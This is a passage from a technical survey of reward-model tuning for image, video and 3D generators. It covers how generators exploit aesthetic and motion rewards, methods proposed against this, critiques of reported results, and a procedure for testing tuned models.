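One remedy is to flatten the reward by giving each picture the lowest score found in a small neighbourhood around it. Suppose a natural-looking picture scores 0.30, and slight changes never take it below 0.29. Another picture scores 0.34 because of a faint pattern, but a slight change can lower its score to 0.25. The second picture gets the higher ordinary reward, but the first gets the higher flattened reward.

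Searching the whole neighbourhood would take too long, so the method takes one small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest:

flattened reward ≈ r(x − ρ · g/‖g‖)

Here x is the picture, g is the reward's gradient and ρ is the step size. The method also makes a small change to the generator's parameters in the direction that most lowers the reward, then trains on the resulting score. Using both changes together worked better than using either alone.

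Kim and Sim tested this with AlignProp, which back-propagates through a random number of the last denoising steps. Ordinary AlignProp training with HPSv2 as the reward raised Stable Diffusion v1.5's HPSv2.1 score from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered its PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With flattening, HPSv2.1 rose to 32.02 and PickScore to 21.53. Weaker optimization alone can't explain the improvement, because the training score also rose further.

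The effect was much smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, a stronger generator. Training with ReFL lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.37, and flattening brought it to 22.41.

During one training run, the reward model's sharpness correlated negatively with PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). This doesn't establish that sharpness caused the scores to decline, since all three could have changed together as training continued.

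The main weakness of the evidence is its choice of evaluation models. HPS, PickScore and ImageReward all learn from general preferences, and HPS and PickScore share a bias towards attractive faces, so agreement among the three could reflect shared bias. Kim and Sim also ran a comparison with 17 people, which they describe as too small for firm conclusions. The method also needs a second gradient calculation for each update, and the version they tested works only with rewards that have a usable gradient.

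### Setting an attainable target for each prompt

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport* blames reward hacking partly on using one target for every prompt. It writes the usual loss as

loss = C − (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …)

where C is a constant that stands for the highest possible reward. A plain wall can't score as highly as a dramatic landscape, so a common target may demand more than a prompt allows.

The formula as written doesn't quite support that argument. C disappears from the gradient, so changing it has no effect on training. A more convincing argument is that this loss keeps pushing scores upward with no stopping point.

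The proposed method, PG-OT, sets one. It generates 50 pictures for each prompt and discards any picture that another one beats. To beat a picture, another must score at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. Suppose three pictures have these scores:

| Picture | Prompt match | Beauty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | Kept |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | Kept |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | Discarded, because B beats it on both |

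The surviving pictures form the Pareto frontier. Training moves the scores of weaker pictures towards this frontier using optimal transport, a matching procedure that keeps the total distance small. A gloomy picture that closely follows its prompt, such as A, can remain a target, whereas a weighted sum would rank it below B if beauty had enough weight.

GPT-4o also periodically inspects pictures for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, the system removes the reward model responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases. The final stage uses only the remaining rewards and updates the frontier with new pictures.

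The overhead is modest. Preparing the frontier took two hours, about 12% of training time, and each training step took 3% longer. The inspections accounted for 0.4% of the cost.

To check for reward hacking, the researchers counted how often a tuned picture beat the base model's picture on all the rewards at once. PG-OT's pictures did so on 48.0% of prompts for ICT and HP together, and on 17.1% for all four rewards. With the best weighted sums, the rates were 29.5% and 13.4%.

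The paper claims an 11-point lead on the first measure over tuning on HP alone, which it lists at 36.2%. The 36.2% figure conflicts with others in the same table. The HP-tuned model won on ICT for 52.5% of prompts and on HP for 90.3%, so it must have won on both for at least 42.7%. Unless the paper counted ties differently, the real lead is at most about five points.

Ten annotators compared the models on 300 prompts. They preferred PG-OT to the base model 76.3% of the time, to the HP-tuned model 61.3% of the time, and to a model tuned on a weighted sum of all four rewards 79.6% of the time. Tuning on the weighted sum apparently did no better than leaving the model untuned. The evidence on prompt match is mixed, since PG-OT beat the base model on ICT for 56.4% of prompts but on CLIP for only 43.6%.

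### A test for a tuned model

None of these remedies removes the need to test the finished generator. A developer can adapt the following procedure to most image models.

1. **Set the limits before training.** Decide how much loss is acceptable on each measure. Otherwise it is easy to excuse a bad result after seeing an attractive picture.

2. **Track scores that training doesn't use.** Choose them to cover different failures, such as a question-answering model for prompt match and a deformity checker. Another preference model trained on similar votes adds little.

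3. **Include requests that conflict with popular taste.** Ask for dark rooms, angry faces and flat lighting. Have people judge each picture against the full request, because a slightly darker picture may still be much too bright.

4. **Use many seeds.** A seed is the number that fixes the starting noise. Twenty seeds for one prompt give 190 pairs of pictures, and the average distance between them measures range. Count only pictures that satisfy the prompt, so that mistakes don't look like variety.

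5. **Run a blind comparison.** Show people pictures from the base and tuned models in random order, without names. Ask separately which matches the prompt and which they prefer. Include grids of several pictures per model, since a single picture can't reveal repetition.

6. **Apply the stopping rule.** Reject every checkpoint that breaks a limit. Of the rest, choose the one with the best prompt match.

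In an invented example, a developer allows deformities to rise by at most 3 percentage points and success on unpopular requests to fall by at most 6. Range must stay at 90 or more, where the base model scores 100.

| Step | Training score | Prompt match | Deformed pictures | Unpopular requests met | Range | Prefer it to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 62% | 12% | 58% | 100 | – |
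| 200 | 0.58 | 68% | 11% | 57% | 97 | 56% |
| 400 | 0.64 | 72% | 12% | 55% | 92 | 61% |
| 600 | 0.69 | 73% | 15% | 44% | 78 | 63% |
| 800 | 0.73 | 69% | 21% | 31% | 55 | 54% |

The training score is highest at step 800, and voters prefer step 600, but the rule selects step 400. Training on to step 600 would raise prompt match by one point but lower the score on unpopular requests by another 11 points and range by 14. Most voters wouldn't notice these losses, because most ordinary requests don't reveal them.

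Sample size matters when a result is close to a limit. If the developer tested 300 unpopular requests, the 3-point fall at step 400 would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so the true result could range from a 5-point gain to an 11-point loss. With 3,000 requests, the margin would be about 2.5 points, which is small enough to show that the fall is within the limit of 6.

The larger test should use new prompts, because the developer used the first set to choose the checkpoint. If step 400 fails the larger test, the developer can test step 200 or train again with less weight on the aesthetic reward.

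## Tuning video generators: motion against appearance and prompt

A video generator has to do everything an image generator does, and also get the movement right, keep people and objects consistent from frame to frame, and put the camera where the user wants it. It can often score higher on one of these by getting worse at another.

Suppose a user asks for "a dog jumping over a red gate", and the generator makes three clips:

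| Clip | Beauty of each frame | Smoothness | Amount of movement | Dog and gate present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog jumps the gate, with some blur | Fair | Fair | High | Yes |
| The dog stands by the gate, almost still | High | High | Low | Yes |
| The dog stands by the gate while the camera shakes | Fair | Low | High | Yes |

Only the first clip shows what the user asked for. A reward for beautiful frames and smoothness favours the near-still clip. A reward for movement doesn't distinguish a jump from a shaking camera, and an object detector passes all three clips.

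Generating video also takes a lot of computing power, and training requires many clips. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, generated 16 clips per prompt. They used 16 high-end graphics processors to tune a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 32 for one with 14 billion, even though they shrank the larger model's training clips to 240 × 416 pixels.

### Three scores instead of one

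Most later work on video rewards uses VideoReward, also called VideoAlign, or compares itself with it. Liu, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025). They used 12 generators to make 108,000 clips from 16,000 prompts and formed 182,000 pairs from them. For each pair, hired annotators chose which clip had better visual quality, which had better motion and which matched the text better, with ties allowed on each.

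The reward model, built on a small vision-language model, gives a separate score for each question. It learns from ties through an extended Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a person prefers A to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + θ · e^(r_B)), with θ = 5

The probability of a tie is whatever remains after the probabilities of the two possible wins. Two clips with equal scores have a two-thirds chance of a tie. If clip A scores 2 points higher than clip B, there is a 60% chance that people prefer A, a 38% chance that they call a tie and a 3% chance that they prefer B. Without this change, the model often gave clearly different scores to clips that people had called equal.

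VideoReward produces its visual and motion scores before it processes the prompt, so rewording the prompt can't change a clip's visual score. The drawback is that neither score can reflect what the user asked for. If a user wants dim, grainy footage of a motionless lake, the clip could lose points on both, and only the text score can offset the loss.

The table shows how often each reward model agreed with people, ignoring ties:

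| Reward model | Older generators, overall | Newer generators, overall | Newer: visual | Newer: motion | Newer: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 71.7% | 50.2% | 47.7% | 51.1% | 50.3% |
| VisionReward | 72.4% | 67.6% | 59.0% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| VideoReward | 72.9% | 73.6% | 75.7% | 74.7% | 72.2% |

VideoScore does well on clips from older generators but no better than guessing on newer ones, so a video reward model can become outdated quickly. Liu and colleagues also collected the labels for the newer test, which may have helped VideoReward if the annotators followed similar instructions. Every pair in VideoReward's training data combined clips from two generators, whereas tuning compares clips from one. For images, judges are less accurate on pairs from the same generator.

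VideoReward samples two frames per second, so it can miss flicker that happens between them.

### A high motion score and ignored prompts

Liu and colleagues then used VideoReward to tune an internal video generator with Flow-DPO, a version of Diffusion-DPO for flow matching. Diffusion-DPO compares errors in predicting noise, but a flow-matching network predicts a direction. If t = 1 is pure noise, the squared noise error is (1 − t)² times the squared direction error. Translating the loss exactly therefore replaces the constant β, which keeps the tuned model near the base model, with β(1 − t)². This is a quarter of β at t = 0.5 and a hundredth at t = 0.9, so the tuned model is almost free to drift from the base model in the noisy early steps.

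They tested this version against one with a constant β, training both on the average of the three VideoReward scores. The win rates below are the share of clips that VideoReward scored higher than the base model's clip for the same prompt, using the public VideoGen-Eval prompt set. VBench's quality and semantic scores come from separate automatic tools.

| Model | VBench quality | VBench semantic | Visual wins | Motion wins | Text wins |
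|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84.4 | 78.5 | – | – | – |
| Further training on preferred clips | 83.1 | 79.0 | 61.3% | 76.1% | 46.4% |
| Reward-weighted fine-tuning | 83.2 | 78.6 | 59.1% | 69.7% | 48.4% |
| Flow-DPO, varying β | 81.5 | 78.4 | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% |
| Flow-DPO, constant β | 84.2 | 80.3 | 91.0% | 81.0% | 68.3% |

The version with varying β beat the constant version on motion by 10 to 13 points on all three sets of prompts in the study. But its clips matched the text worse than the base model's 72% of the time, and its VBench quality score fell by almost 3 points even though VideoReward showed a large visual improvement. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking and report visible artefacts. They suggest that varying β trains the network unevenly because the same weights handle every noise level.

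Another of their experiments shows how strongly motion and text can conflict. They used the reward's gradient to steer each clip during generation, without changing the generator's weights. When the reward counted only visual and motion quality, the clips won 86.4% of comparisons on visual quality, 93.2% on motion and only 26.7% on text. Flow-DPO with varying β had nearly the same results, so that training run had roughly the same effect as ignoring the text score. When the reward counted only text, the clips won 70.4% on text and 46.5% on motion.

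VideoReward both judged the win rates in the table and relabelled the training pairs, so the win rates favour any method that learns to match its scoring. On VBench, which is a better check, the constant version gained 1.8 points on semantics and lost 0.2 on quality. Liu and colleagues report that human evaluators also preferred the constant version to the base model.

Even this version degraded when trained for too long. Training only a small set of added weights limited the damage. The paper also warns that VideoReward can keep giving high scores after people see a marked drop in quality.

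### Adding the rewards together

Li and colleagues identify two ways a composite reward can fail in GRPO training. The generator can take shortcuts, raising its motion score with flicker or camera shake, or improving its match to the text by producing less motion. The reward can also saturate, giving all the clips for a prompt nearly the same score, so it no longer separates good clips from bad ones.

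Saturation can do more harm than it seems. In this invented example, four clips have nearly equal visual scores but very different motion scores:

| | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Clip 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual score | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Motion score | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Sum of the two separate advantages | −0.34 | 0.55 | −0.55 | 0.34 |
| Advantage of the averaged scores | −1.35 | −0.43 | 0.43 | 1.35 |

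The third row adds separate advantages, as DanceGRPO usually does. Clip 2 comes out best and clip 3 worst because of a visual difference of 0.01 that is probably noise. Averaging the scores first, as in the last row, avoids this.

Li and colleagues' method, TaRoS, combines the scores before calculating advantages and also adjusts each reward's weight for every group of clips. It measures how well a reward separates a group of G clips with

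S = (√G − sum of scores / √(sum of squared scores)) / (√G − 1)

which is 0 when all the scores are equal and 1 when a single clip has the only score above zero. It then puts the rewards in order, from basic visual quality to more advanced qualities, and calculates

utility of reward j = h(average score − threshold) + β · (S_j − S_next)

weight of reward j = e^(utility of j) / sum of e^(utility) over all rewards

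Here h is a smooth S-shaped function, and β (not the KL weight) sets how much separation matters. The first term gives more weight to a reward with a high average, and the second to one that separates the clips better than the next reward in the order.

These terms can cancel. In the example above, with the threshold of 0.75 that Li and colleagues used for their smaller model, β = 0.3 and an ordinary sigmoid for h, both rewards get a weight of almost exactly 0.5. The visual reward loses weight because it has saturated, but gains about as much because its average is high. All the protection here comes from combining the scores first. If the study's DanceGRPO runs used that method's normal rule, some of TaRoS's advantage could also come from combining the scores first.

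The table shows VBench results for the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, an open video generator from Alibaba. The judge supplies the reward. The 7B and 72B judges are two sizes of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL.

| Method | Judge | Spatial relationships | Object class | Multiple objects | Image quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 68.08 | 74.84 | 59.14 | 67.65 | 79.58 |
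| DanceGRPO | VideoAlign | 62.89 | 77.68 | 57.54 | 66.61 | 79.46 |
| DanceGRPO | 72B | 66.34 | 77.32 | 59.16 | 67.31 | 79.72 |
| TaRoS | VideoAlign | 67.16 | 76.42 | 59.73 | 67.92 | 79.84 |
| TaRoS | 7B | 72.78 | 77.93 | 60.46 | 67.83 | 79.90 |
| TaRoS | 72B | 72.00 | 74.21 | 63.49 | 68.49 | 80.56 |

Fine-tuning with DanceGRPO and VideoAlign as the reward model made the requested object more likely to appear but less likely to be in the right place. The total score barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed both effects. One plausible explanation is that VideoAlign's text score depends more on whether an object is present than on where it is, as do the scores of several image reward models.

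Both the judge and the method affected the results. Switching DanceGRPO from VideoAlign to the 72B judge raised the spatial score by 3.5 points, and switching from DanceGRPO to TaRoS with that judge raised it by another 5.7 points. TaRoS with VideoAlign scored slightly below the base model. Even with the 72B judge, the object class score ended up below the base model's.

Li and colleagues prefer the large judge because it scores real stock footage more evenly across subjects, whereas VideoAlign scores some subjects much higher than others. But a judge that gave every clip roughly the same score would also pass this test, and it would be useless for training.

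The evidence on motion is more limited. The published results for this model include no VBench measure of movement. In one study, 65 raters judged the motion in TaRoS's clips better than the base model's in 47.6% of comparisons and worse in 18.9%, but they didn't compare TaRoS with DanceGRPO.

VideoAlign's motion score rose only from 0.291 to 0.309 with TaRoS. The score also depended on β, falling from 0.36 at β = 0.1 to 0.28 at β = 0.5, which is below the base model. Li and colleagues describe the method as robust to β, but this drop in the motion score is larger than the reported gain.

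### Judging a clip before it is finished

The reward models discussed so far score finished clips. ReFL must therefore decode the compressed clip into full frames before it can back-propagate the score. Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, ran out of memory doing this for all 81 frames of a clip. ReFL also trains only the late denoising steps, after the broad pattern of movement is set.

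Their solution is to build the reward model from the video generator itself, which already knows how to process noisy, compressed clips. The reward model, PAVRM, takes the first eight blocks of Wan2.1's 14-billion-parameter network and adds a small network that produces a score. Mi and colleagues trained it on clips that annotators had marked as having acceptable or unacceptable motion, with a random amount of noise added to each clip. The tuning method, PRFL, then repeats these steps:

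1. Start from pure noise and remove noise up to a randomly chosen step, without storing the calculation.
2. Take one more step and store it.
3. Score the unfinished clip with PAVRM.
4. Back-propagate the score through that one step.

Between these updates, the generator also trains normally on real videos, which limits how far it drifts. Each step took 51 seconds, compared with 72 for a version of ReFL that scored only the first frame.

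PAVRM classified 84.2% of test clips correctly at 720p, averaged over all noise levels, while VideoAlign got 78.8% on finished clips. PAVRM's accuracy hardly varied with noise and was still 83.4% in the noisiest fifth. Mi and colleagues had removed the borderline clips, which makes the task easier. But the same generator made all the clips, so this test is closer to what happens during tuning than a comparison between different generators would be.

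*GenRM-Flow* goes a step further and does without the added scoring network. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *GenRM-Flow*, first train a copy of the generator on preference pairs with DPO. They then add noise to a clip and compare how well the base model and the copy can predict the direction back to it:

reward at noise level t = β · (base model's squared error − trained copy's squared error)

This reward is the gain from Diffusion-DPO's loss, used as a score. If the base model's error on a clip is 0.20 and the copy's is 0.17, the reward is 0.03β. If the copy's error is higher than the base model's, the reward is negative. The copy has learned to reconstruct the kind of clip that people prefer, so a low error on a clip suggests that people would like it.

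Fu and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model on the same pairs, labelled for motion quality:

| Reward model | Built on | Least noisy fifth | Middle fifth | Noisiest fifth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAlign | Qwen3-VL-8B | – | – | – | 78.3% |
| PAVRM | Wan2.1, 1.3B | 77.2% | 78.3% | 71.3% | 76.1% |
| PAVRM | Wan2.1, 14B | 81.9% | 84.8% | 78.0% | 82.6% |
| GenRM-Flow | Wan2.1, 1.3B | 87.8% | 88.5% | 81.0% | 86.8% |
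| GenRM-Flow | Wan2.1, 14B | 89.1% | 90.5% | 84.6% | 89.0% |

The small version of GenRM-Flow is more accurate than the large version of PAVRM at every noise level, but all the accuracies may be too high. Fu and colleagues made 84,597 pairs from 48,757 clips and set aside test pairs at random, so many test clips probably also appeared in training pairs. A reward model could also get many pairs right by recognising which of the ten generators made each clip, which would not help in tuning.

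GenRM-Flow worked better than the other two as the reward for tuning. On VBench, it raised the dynamic degree of the 14B model from 65.5 to 74.9, compared with 71.8 for PAVRM and 70.4 for VideoAlign. Dynamic degree is the percentage of clips that a program counts as containing substantial movement. The human action score, which measures whether people perform the action named in the prompt, rose from 95.4 to 97.7, so the extra movement doesn't seem to have made the model worse at showing the requested action.

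### Do the early steps matter for motion?

Mi and colleagues tested this by giving feedback on only one third of the denoising steps at a time. The table also includes a model that had only the ordinary training on real videos.

| Steps that got feedback | Dynamic degree, own prompts | Dynamic degree, VBench | Human anatomy, VBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.0 | 68.1 | 74.4 |
| None, trained on real videos | 44.0 | 62.5 | 84.8 |
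| Early third | 51.0 | 48.6 | 78.5 |
| Middle third | 51.0 | 76.4 | 80.9 |
| Late third | 44.0 | 58.3 | 84.1 |
| All steps | 68.0 | 76.4 | 89.8 |

On Mi and colleagues' own prompts, training on real videos accounts for nearly half of PRFL's improvement in movement. Feedback on late steps added nothing further, while feedback on early or middle steps added 7 points and feedback on all steps added 24. This supports the idea that the movement is set before the late steps.

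On VBench, however, feedback on early steps alone reduced movement to well below the base model's level, and feedback on the middle steps did best. The percentages are consistent with a count of 72 clips, so small differences mean little, but the early-step result is 14 clips below the base model's. The safest reading is that feedback should cover the whole process.

PRFL scores the unfinished clips that the generator produces along the way. GenRM-Flow instead adds fresh noise to the finished clip. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that its score for a noisy stage therefore reflects the final result, not what the generator did at that stage.

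Neither reward model was trained on labels for prompt compliance. Dynamic degree doesn't measure compliance either, since it counts movement whether or not the user wanted any. At 720p, PRFL raised dynamic degree from 25 to 81 on Mi and colleagues' own prompts. That is an improvement for a user who asks for a dancer, but one who asks for a motionless lake needs a generator that can also produce still scenes.

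### What developers combine in practice

The delivery company Meituan used several rewards to tune LongCat-Video, an open generator with 13.6 billion parameters. The Meituan LongCat Team (2025), in *LongCat-Video Technical Report*, describes four scores:

| Score | Model | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | HPSv3 | Every frame, always with the prompt "A high-quality image" |
| Visual quality and text match | HPSv3 | The best-scoring 30% of frames, with the clip's own caption |
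| Motion quality | Fine-tuned VideoAlign | The clip in greyscale |
| Text match | Fine-tuned VideoAlign | The clip in colour, with its caption |

When the team trained on HPSv3 alone, the generator drifted towards static clips, because HPSv3 scores single frames and doesn't measure movement. Adding the motion reward counteracted this. The greyscale conversion removes another shortcut, because the motion model had learned to give certain colours higher scores.

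Using only the best 30% of frames makes sense for a clip whose content changes, since a caption about a man who opens a door and then sits down won't fit every frame. But it also lets an object vanish for much of the clip without lowering this score.

LongCat-Video adds the advantages from the different rewards, as DanceGRPO does, but reduces the influence of small score differences. It divides each score's difference from the group average by the largest standard deviation of any group in the batch, rather than by the group's own. If one group has a standard deviation of 0.005 and the largest is 0.224, a typical advantage in the first group shrinks from 1 to about 0.02. The clips for a prompt also start from the same noise and differ only in the randomness added at one step, so training can attribute any difference in their scores to that step.

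*A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026), whose first author also led DanceGRPO, combines rewards for video aesthetics, image aesthetics, motion quality and text match. Xue, Fu and colleagues tune the weights by hand, leave out the KL penalty and say their primary objective is the best visual quality. Their description of the training data lists text-image match in place of motion quality, so it isn't clear how they trained the motion reward.

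Human evaluators rated each clip as better than, the same as or worse than a competing clip. Xue and colleagues report a 31% overall improvement on this measure from reward training, with large gains in visual quality and motion but a modest one in text match. They attribute the modest gain to the limited accuracy of their text reward. The weighting of the rewards may also have contributed, since two of the four measure aesthetics. Training a language model to rewrite the user's prompts added another 20%, again mainly from appearance and motion, while text match stayed about the same.

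## Whether gains carry over between images, video, sound and 3D

Developers have far more preference data for images than for video, sound or 3D objects, so reusing what works for images would save them a lot of work. The evidence that gains carry over is strongest for the tuning methods. Flow-GRPO, which improved counting and spelling in an image generator, also improved a sound generator with nearly the same settings. There is also good evidence that a reward model trained on several media scores each of them more accurately than one trained on a single medium. Using an image reward to steer another kind of generator is much less reliable, because the reward can't measure anything that a single picture doesn't contain, such as movement.

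### Image rewards in a video pipeline

In many video tools, an image generator turns the prompt into a still picture, called the anchor, and a video generator animates it. If better anchors made better clips, a developer could tune the image generator on image rewards instead of tuning the video generator, which takes more compute.

Xu, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Golden Anchor for Video Generation*. They used the image generator Z-Image-Turbo to make four anchors for each of 12,354 prompts, and the video generator HunyuanVideo-1.5 to turn each anchor into a five-second clip. Generating the clips took roughly 4,100 hours on a graphics processor, at about five minutes per clip. They scored the anchors with UniPercept, which rates a picture's aesthetics, quality, and structure and texture. They scored the clips with VideoReward, which rates visual quality, motion and match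 to the text.

Across the 49,416 records, the anchor's aesthetics and quality barely predicted the video scores. None of these correlations exceeded 0.118, so each accounts for at most 1.4% of the variation in a video score. The structure-and-texture score correlated negatively with the clip's visual quality and motion, so anchors with more fine detail tended to produce lower-scoring clips.

The true link may be somewhat stronger than measured, because each anchor had only one clip and randomness in the video generator adds variation that no property of the anchor could predict. The correlations also pool all the prompts, whereas tuning compares anchors made for the same prompt.

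Xu and colleagues therefore also tuned the image generator. They paired up the anchors for each prompt, picked the winners in several ways, and used DPO to train a separate copy of Z-Image-Turbo on each set of labels. The table shows the overall VideoReward score of the resulting clips. The clips used for labelling all came from HunyuanVideo-1.5, so the other three video generators test whether the effect carries over.

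| What picked the winning anchor | HunyuanVideo-1.5 | LTX-Video | CogVideoX-1.5 | Kling v3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | −0.014 | −0.328 | −0.284 | +0.394 |
| Image scores of the anchor | −0.531 | −0.763 | −0.727 | −0.862 |
| HPSv3 scores of the clip's frames | −0.493 | −0.672 | −0.716 | −0.160 |
| UniPercept scores of the clip's frames | −0.171 | −0.448 | −0.380 | −0.025 |
| VideoReward score of the clip | +0.131 | −0.224 | −0.129 | +0.909 |

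Every image-based label lowered the video score on every video generator, even when the label came from the finished clip's frames. The clearest case is Kling v3 Pro, a commercial model. After tuning on image scores of the anchor, the average HPSv3 score of Kling's frames rose from 8.24 to 9.56, while the video score fell from +0.394 to −0.862.

It is less certain that viewers would find these clips worse. Averaged over six VBench measures, they scored higher than the untuned clips on all four video generators. On HunyuanVideo-1.5 and LTX-Video, the increase came mainly from better-looking frames, while movement decreased. On Kling, most of it came from movement. Image and video scorers gave conflicting results for the clips, and because no people rated them, the study doesn't show which scorers better match viewers' judgments.

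The effect of image rewards on movement was also hard to predict. The share of clips with substantial movement fell by about 4% on two of the video generators, but rose by about 4% on CogVideoX-1.5 and by 32% on Kling. These are relative changes, and the Kling result comes from only 50 clips, of which 34 had substantial movement before and 45 after.

Tuning on video feedback gave more consistent results. It raised the video score on all four generators, which is partly expected because VideoReward both picked the winners and judged the results. VBench provides better evidence, with the average rising by 3.0% to 8.5% and movement by 6% to 38%. The frames' HPSv3 scores also rose, though by less than with image rewards, which lowered the video score in this pipeline.

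This result may not extend far, for two reasons. First, Xu and colleagues chose video generators whose movement had room to increase and responded to the anchor. They also tested the anchor on a fifth model, Wan, where it rarely changed whether a clip counted as moving, but they report no tuning results for that model. Second, the gains were in movement and appearance, while VBench's measure of how well a clip matches its prompt rose by less than 1.5% on every generator.

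Even the video reward was vulnerable to something like reward hacking. Z-Image-Turbo generates an image in very few steps, and tuning few-step models can damage the videos made from their images. The researchers therefore attached a ready-made adapter during training and removed it afterwards. Without the adapter, the VideoReward gain on HunyuanVideo-1.5 was about twice as large (0.289 against 0.145), but movement was 2% below the untuned level instead of 6% above it.

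### Why frame scores favour still clips

Developers can also apply an image reward directly to a video by scoring the frames and averaging the scores. Suppose a user asks for a spinning dancer, and four frames score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8 because the dancer's arms blur during the turn. The clip scores 0.70. A clip that holds the first frame throughout scores 0.9, although the dancer never moves.

Pu and Kong (2026), in *NoisEasier*, measured this effect on T2V-Turbo, a fast video generator. They left its weights fixed and adjusted the random noise each clip is generated from 25 times to raise a reward. All figures below are VBench percentages.

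| Reward | Multiple objects | Spatial relations | Clips with substantial movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 46.6 | 70.8 |
| HPSv2, averaged over frames | 64.7 | 46.2 | 54.7 |
| ImageReward, averaged over frames | 73.8 | 47.2 | 61.1 |
| ViCLIP (matches short clips to text) | 68.1 | 41.9 | 63.9 |
| Motion reward | 47.7 | 42.1 | 85.6 |
| All four combined | 76.6 | 48.9 | 71.4 |

The image rewards made the requested objects appear much more often. They did little to improve the objects' positions, which image scorers also judge inaccurately in still pictures. They also made the clips noticeably more static.

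Fine-tuning with ViCLIP as the reward model also reduced movement, even though ViCLIP was trained on videos and their captions. Training a reward model on video is therefore not enough to prevent this. The reward also has to penalise still clips when the user asked for action, and measuring similarity to the caption may barely do that.

The motion reward tracks how far each part of the picture shifts between frames and subtracts the average shift, so a moving camera doesn't count as a moving subject. It also penalises abrupt changes. Used alone, it increased movement but made the requested objects less likely to appear. The combination kept movement at about its original level while improving the other two measures.

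Pu and Kong changed the noise rather than the generator, but training LongCat-Video on HPSv3 alone had a similar effect. Pu and Kong also fine-tuned T2V-Turbo on their mixed reward, which raised its multiple-objects score to 73.5 and its movement score to 74.7. But they trained on VBench's own prompts, so those scores are probably too high.

The Golden Anchor results seem to conflict with this, because tuning on the HPSv3 scores of frames increased movement on three of the four video generators. The results may differ because Xu and colleagues tuned only the image generator, so training could change the starting picture but could not train the video generator to produce less movement.

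### Image rewards for 3D objects

A program can render a 3D object from several angles and score the pictures with an image reward model. Nabla-R2D3, a method for tuning 3D generators, uses image rewards this way.

*Omni-Reward* gives some idea of how well such scorers judge 3D objects. Its benchmark has 3,725 pairs of outputs from nine tasks covering text, images, video, sound and 3D. Each pair has a written criterion, and three annotators decided which output met it better. The table shows accuracy on pairs with a clear winner, so random guessing would score 50%.

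| Scorer | Images | Video | 3D | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 69.6% | 76.0% | 67.1% | 57.5% |
| HPSv2 | 73.7% | 73.6% | 70.5% | 60.9% |
| UnifiedReward | 68.9% | 79.8% | 68.6% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 73.2% | 77.7% | 73.9% |

PickScore and HPSv2 were trained only on image preferences, but they judge 3D objects nearly as well as images. They do at least as well on video, where PickScore beats GPT-4o. HPSv2 may have an advantage on images because some of the test pairs come from its own dataset.

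Image scorers can judge video this well and still be poor rewards for it. The video pairs come from up to eight fairly old generators, whose clips probably differ a great deal in picture quality, so a scorer can get many of those pairs right by looking at individual frames. Tuning compares clips from a single generator and searches for outputs that raise the score, including static ones.

The 3D result is more relevant to tuning because all the objects came from one generator. But scoring each view separately would miss contradictions between views. For example, a mug with a handle visible from every side could look fine in each view but be impossible to make. Image rewards are therefore probably safer for improving an object's colour and texture than for correcting its shape.

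Image editing is the weakest of the four tasks for the specialised scorers, and UnifiedReward does slightly worse than guessing on it. An edit has to make the requested change and leave the rest of the image alone, but training on text-to-image pairs doesn't require a scorer to check the second requirement.

### One reward model for several media

Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, trained UnifiedReward on about 236,000 examples from existing datasets. Some examples contain judgments of generated images and videos, and others contain judgments of a model's written answers to questions about them, which the paper calls understanding tasks.

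To see whether these tasks help one another, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on different combinations.

| Training data | Images (GenAI-Bench) | Video (GenAI-Bench) | Video (VideoGen-RewardBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 51.4% | 50.2% |
| Generated outputs in the tested medium | 64.0% | 69.4% | 62.4% |
| The same, plus understanding tasks in that medium | 65.9% | 71.6% | 64.9% |
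| Generated images and generated videos | 67.6% | 73.6% | 70.7% |
| Everything | 70.9% | 77.2% | 79.3% |

Adding generated images to the video training data raised accuracy by 8 points on VideoGen-RewardBench, which has clips from newer generators. Adding videos to the image training data raised image accuracy by nearly 4 points. Video probably benefited more because it had less data of its own, only 10,000 labelled pairs.

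However, image data was a poor substitute for video data. A model trained only on generated images scored 55.2% on video, up from 50.2% before training, while training on generated videos raised the score to 62.4%. (The paper labels the video test GenAI-Bench, but the figures match its results for VideoGen-RewardBench.) Transfer from video to images worked better, with a model trained only on generated videos scoring 60.2% on images.

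The full model also trained for longer than the single-task models. To check whether this explained its lead, Wang and colleagues repeated the single-task models' data so that they trained for the same number of steps. Their accuracy rose by only about 1 point, to 65.0% on images and 63.1% on video, which rules out longer training as the main cause. Because the single-task models got no new data, the test doesn't show whether examples from other media help more than new examples from the same medium.

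More data from other tasks doesn't always help. With 10,000 examples of each task, accuracy was 62.1% on images and 71.5% on video. When the researchers tripled the data for every task except generated video, accuracy rose to 66.0% on images but fell to 69.8% on video. When they tripled the generated-video data as well, accuracy on video rose to 72.9%. The changes on video are small and could partly be noise, but they suggest that accuracy on a medium can fall when its share of the training data shrinks.

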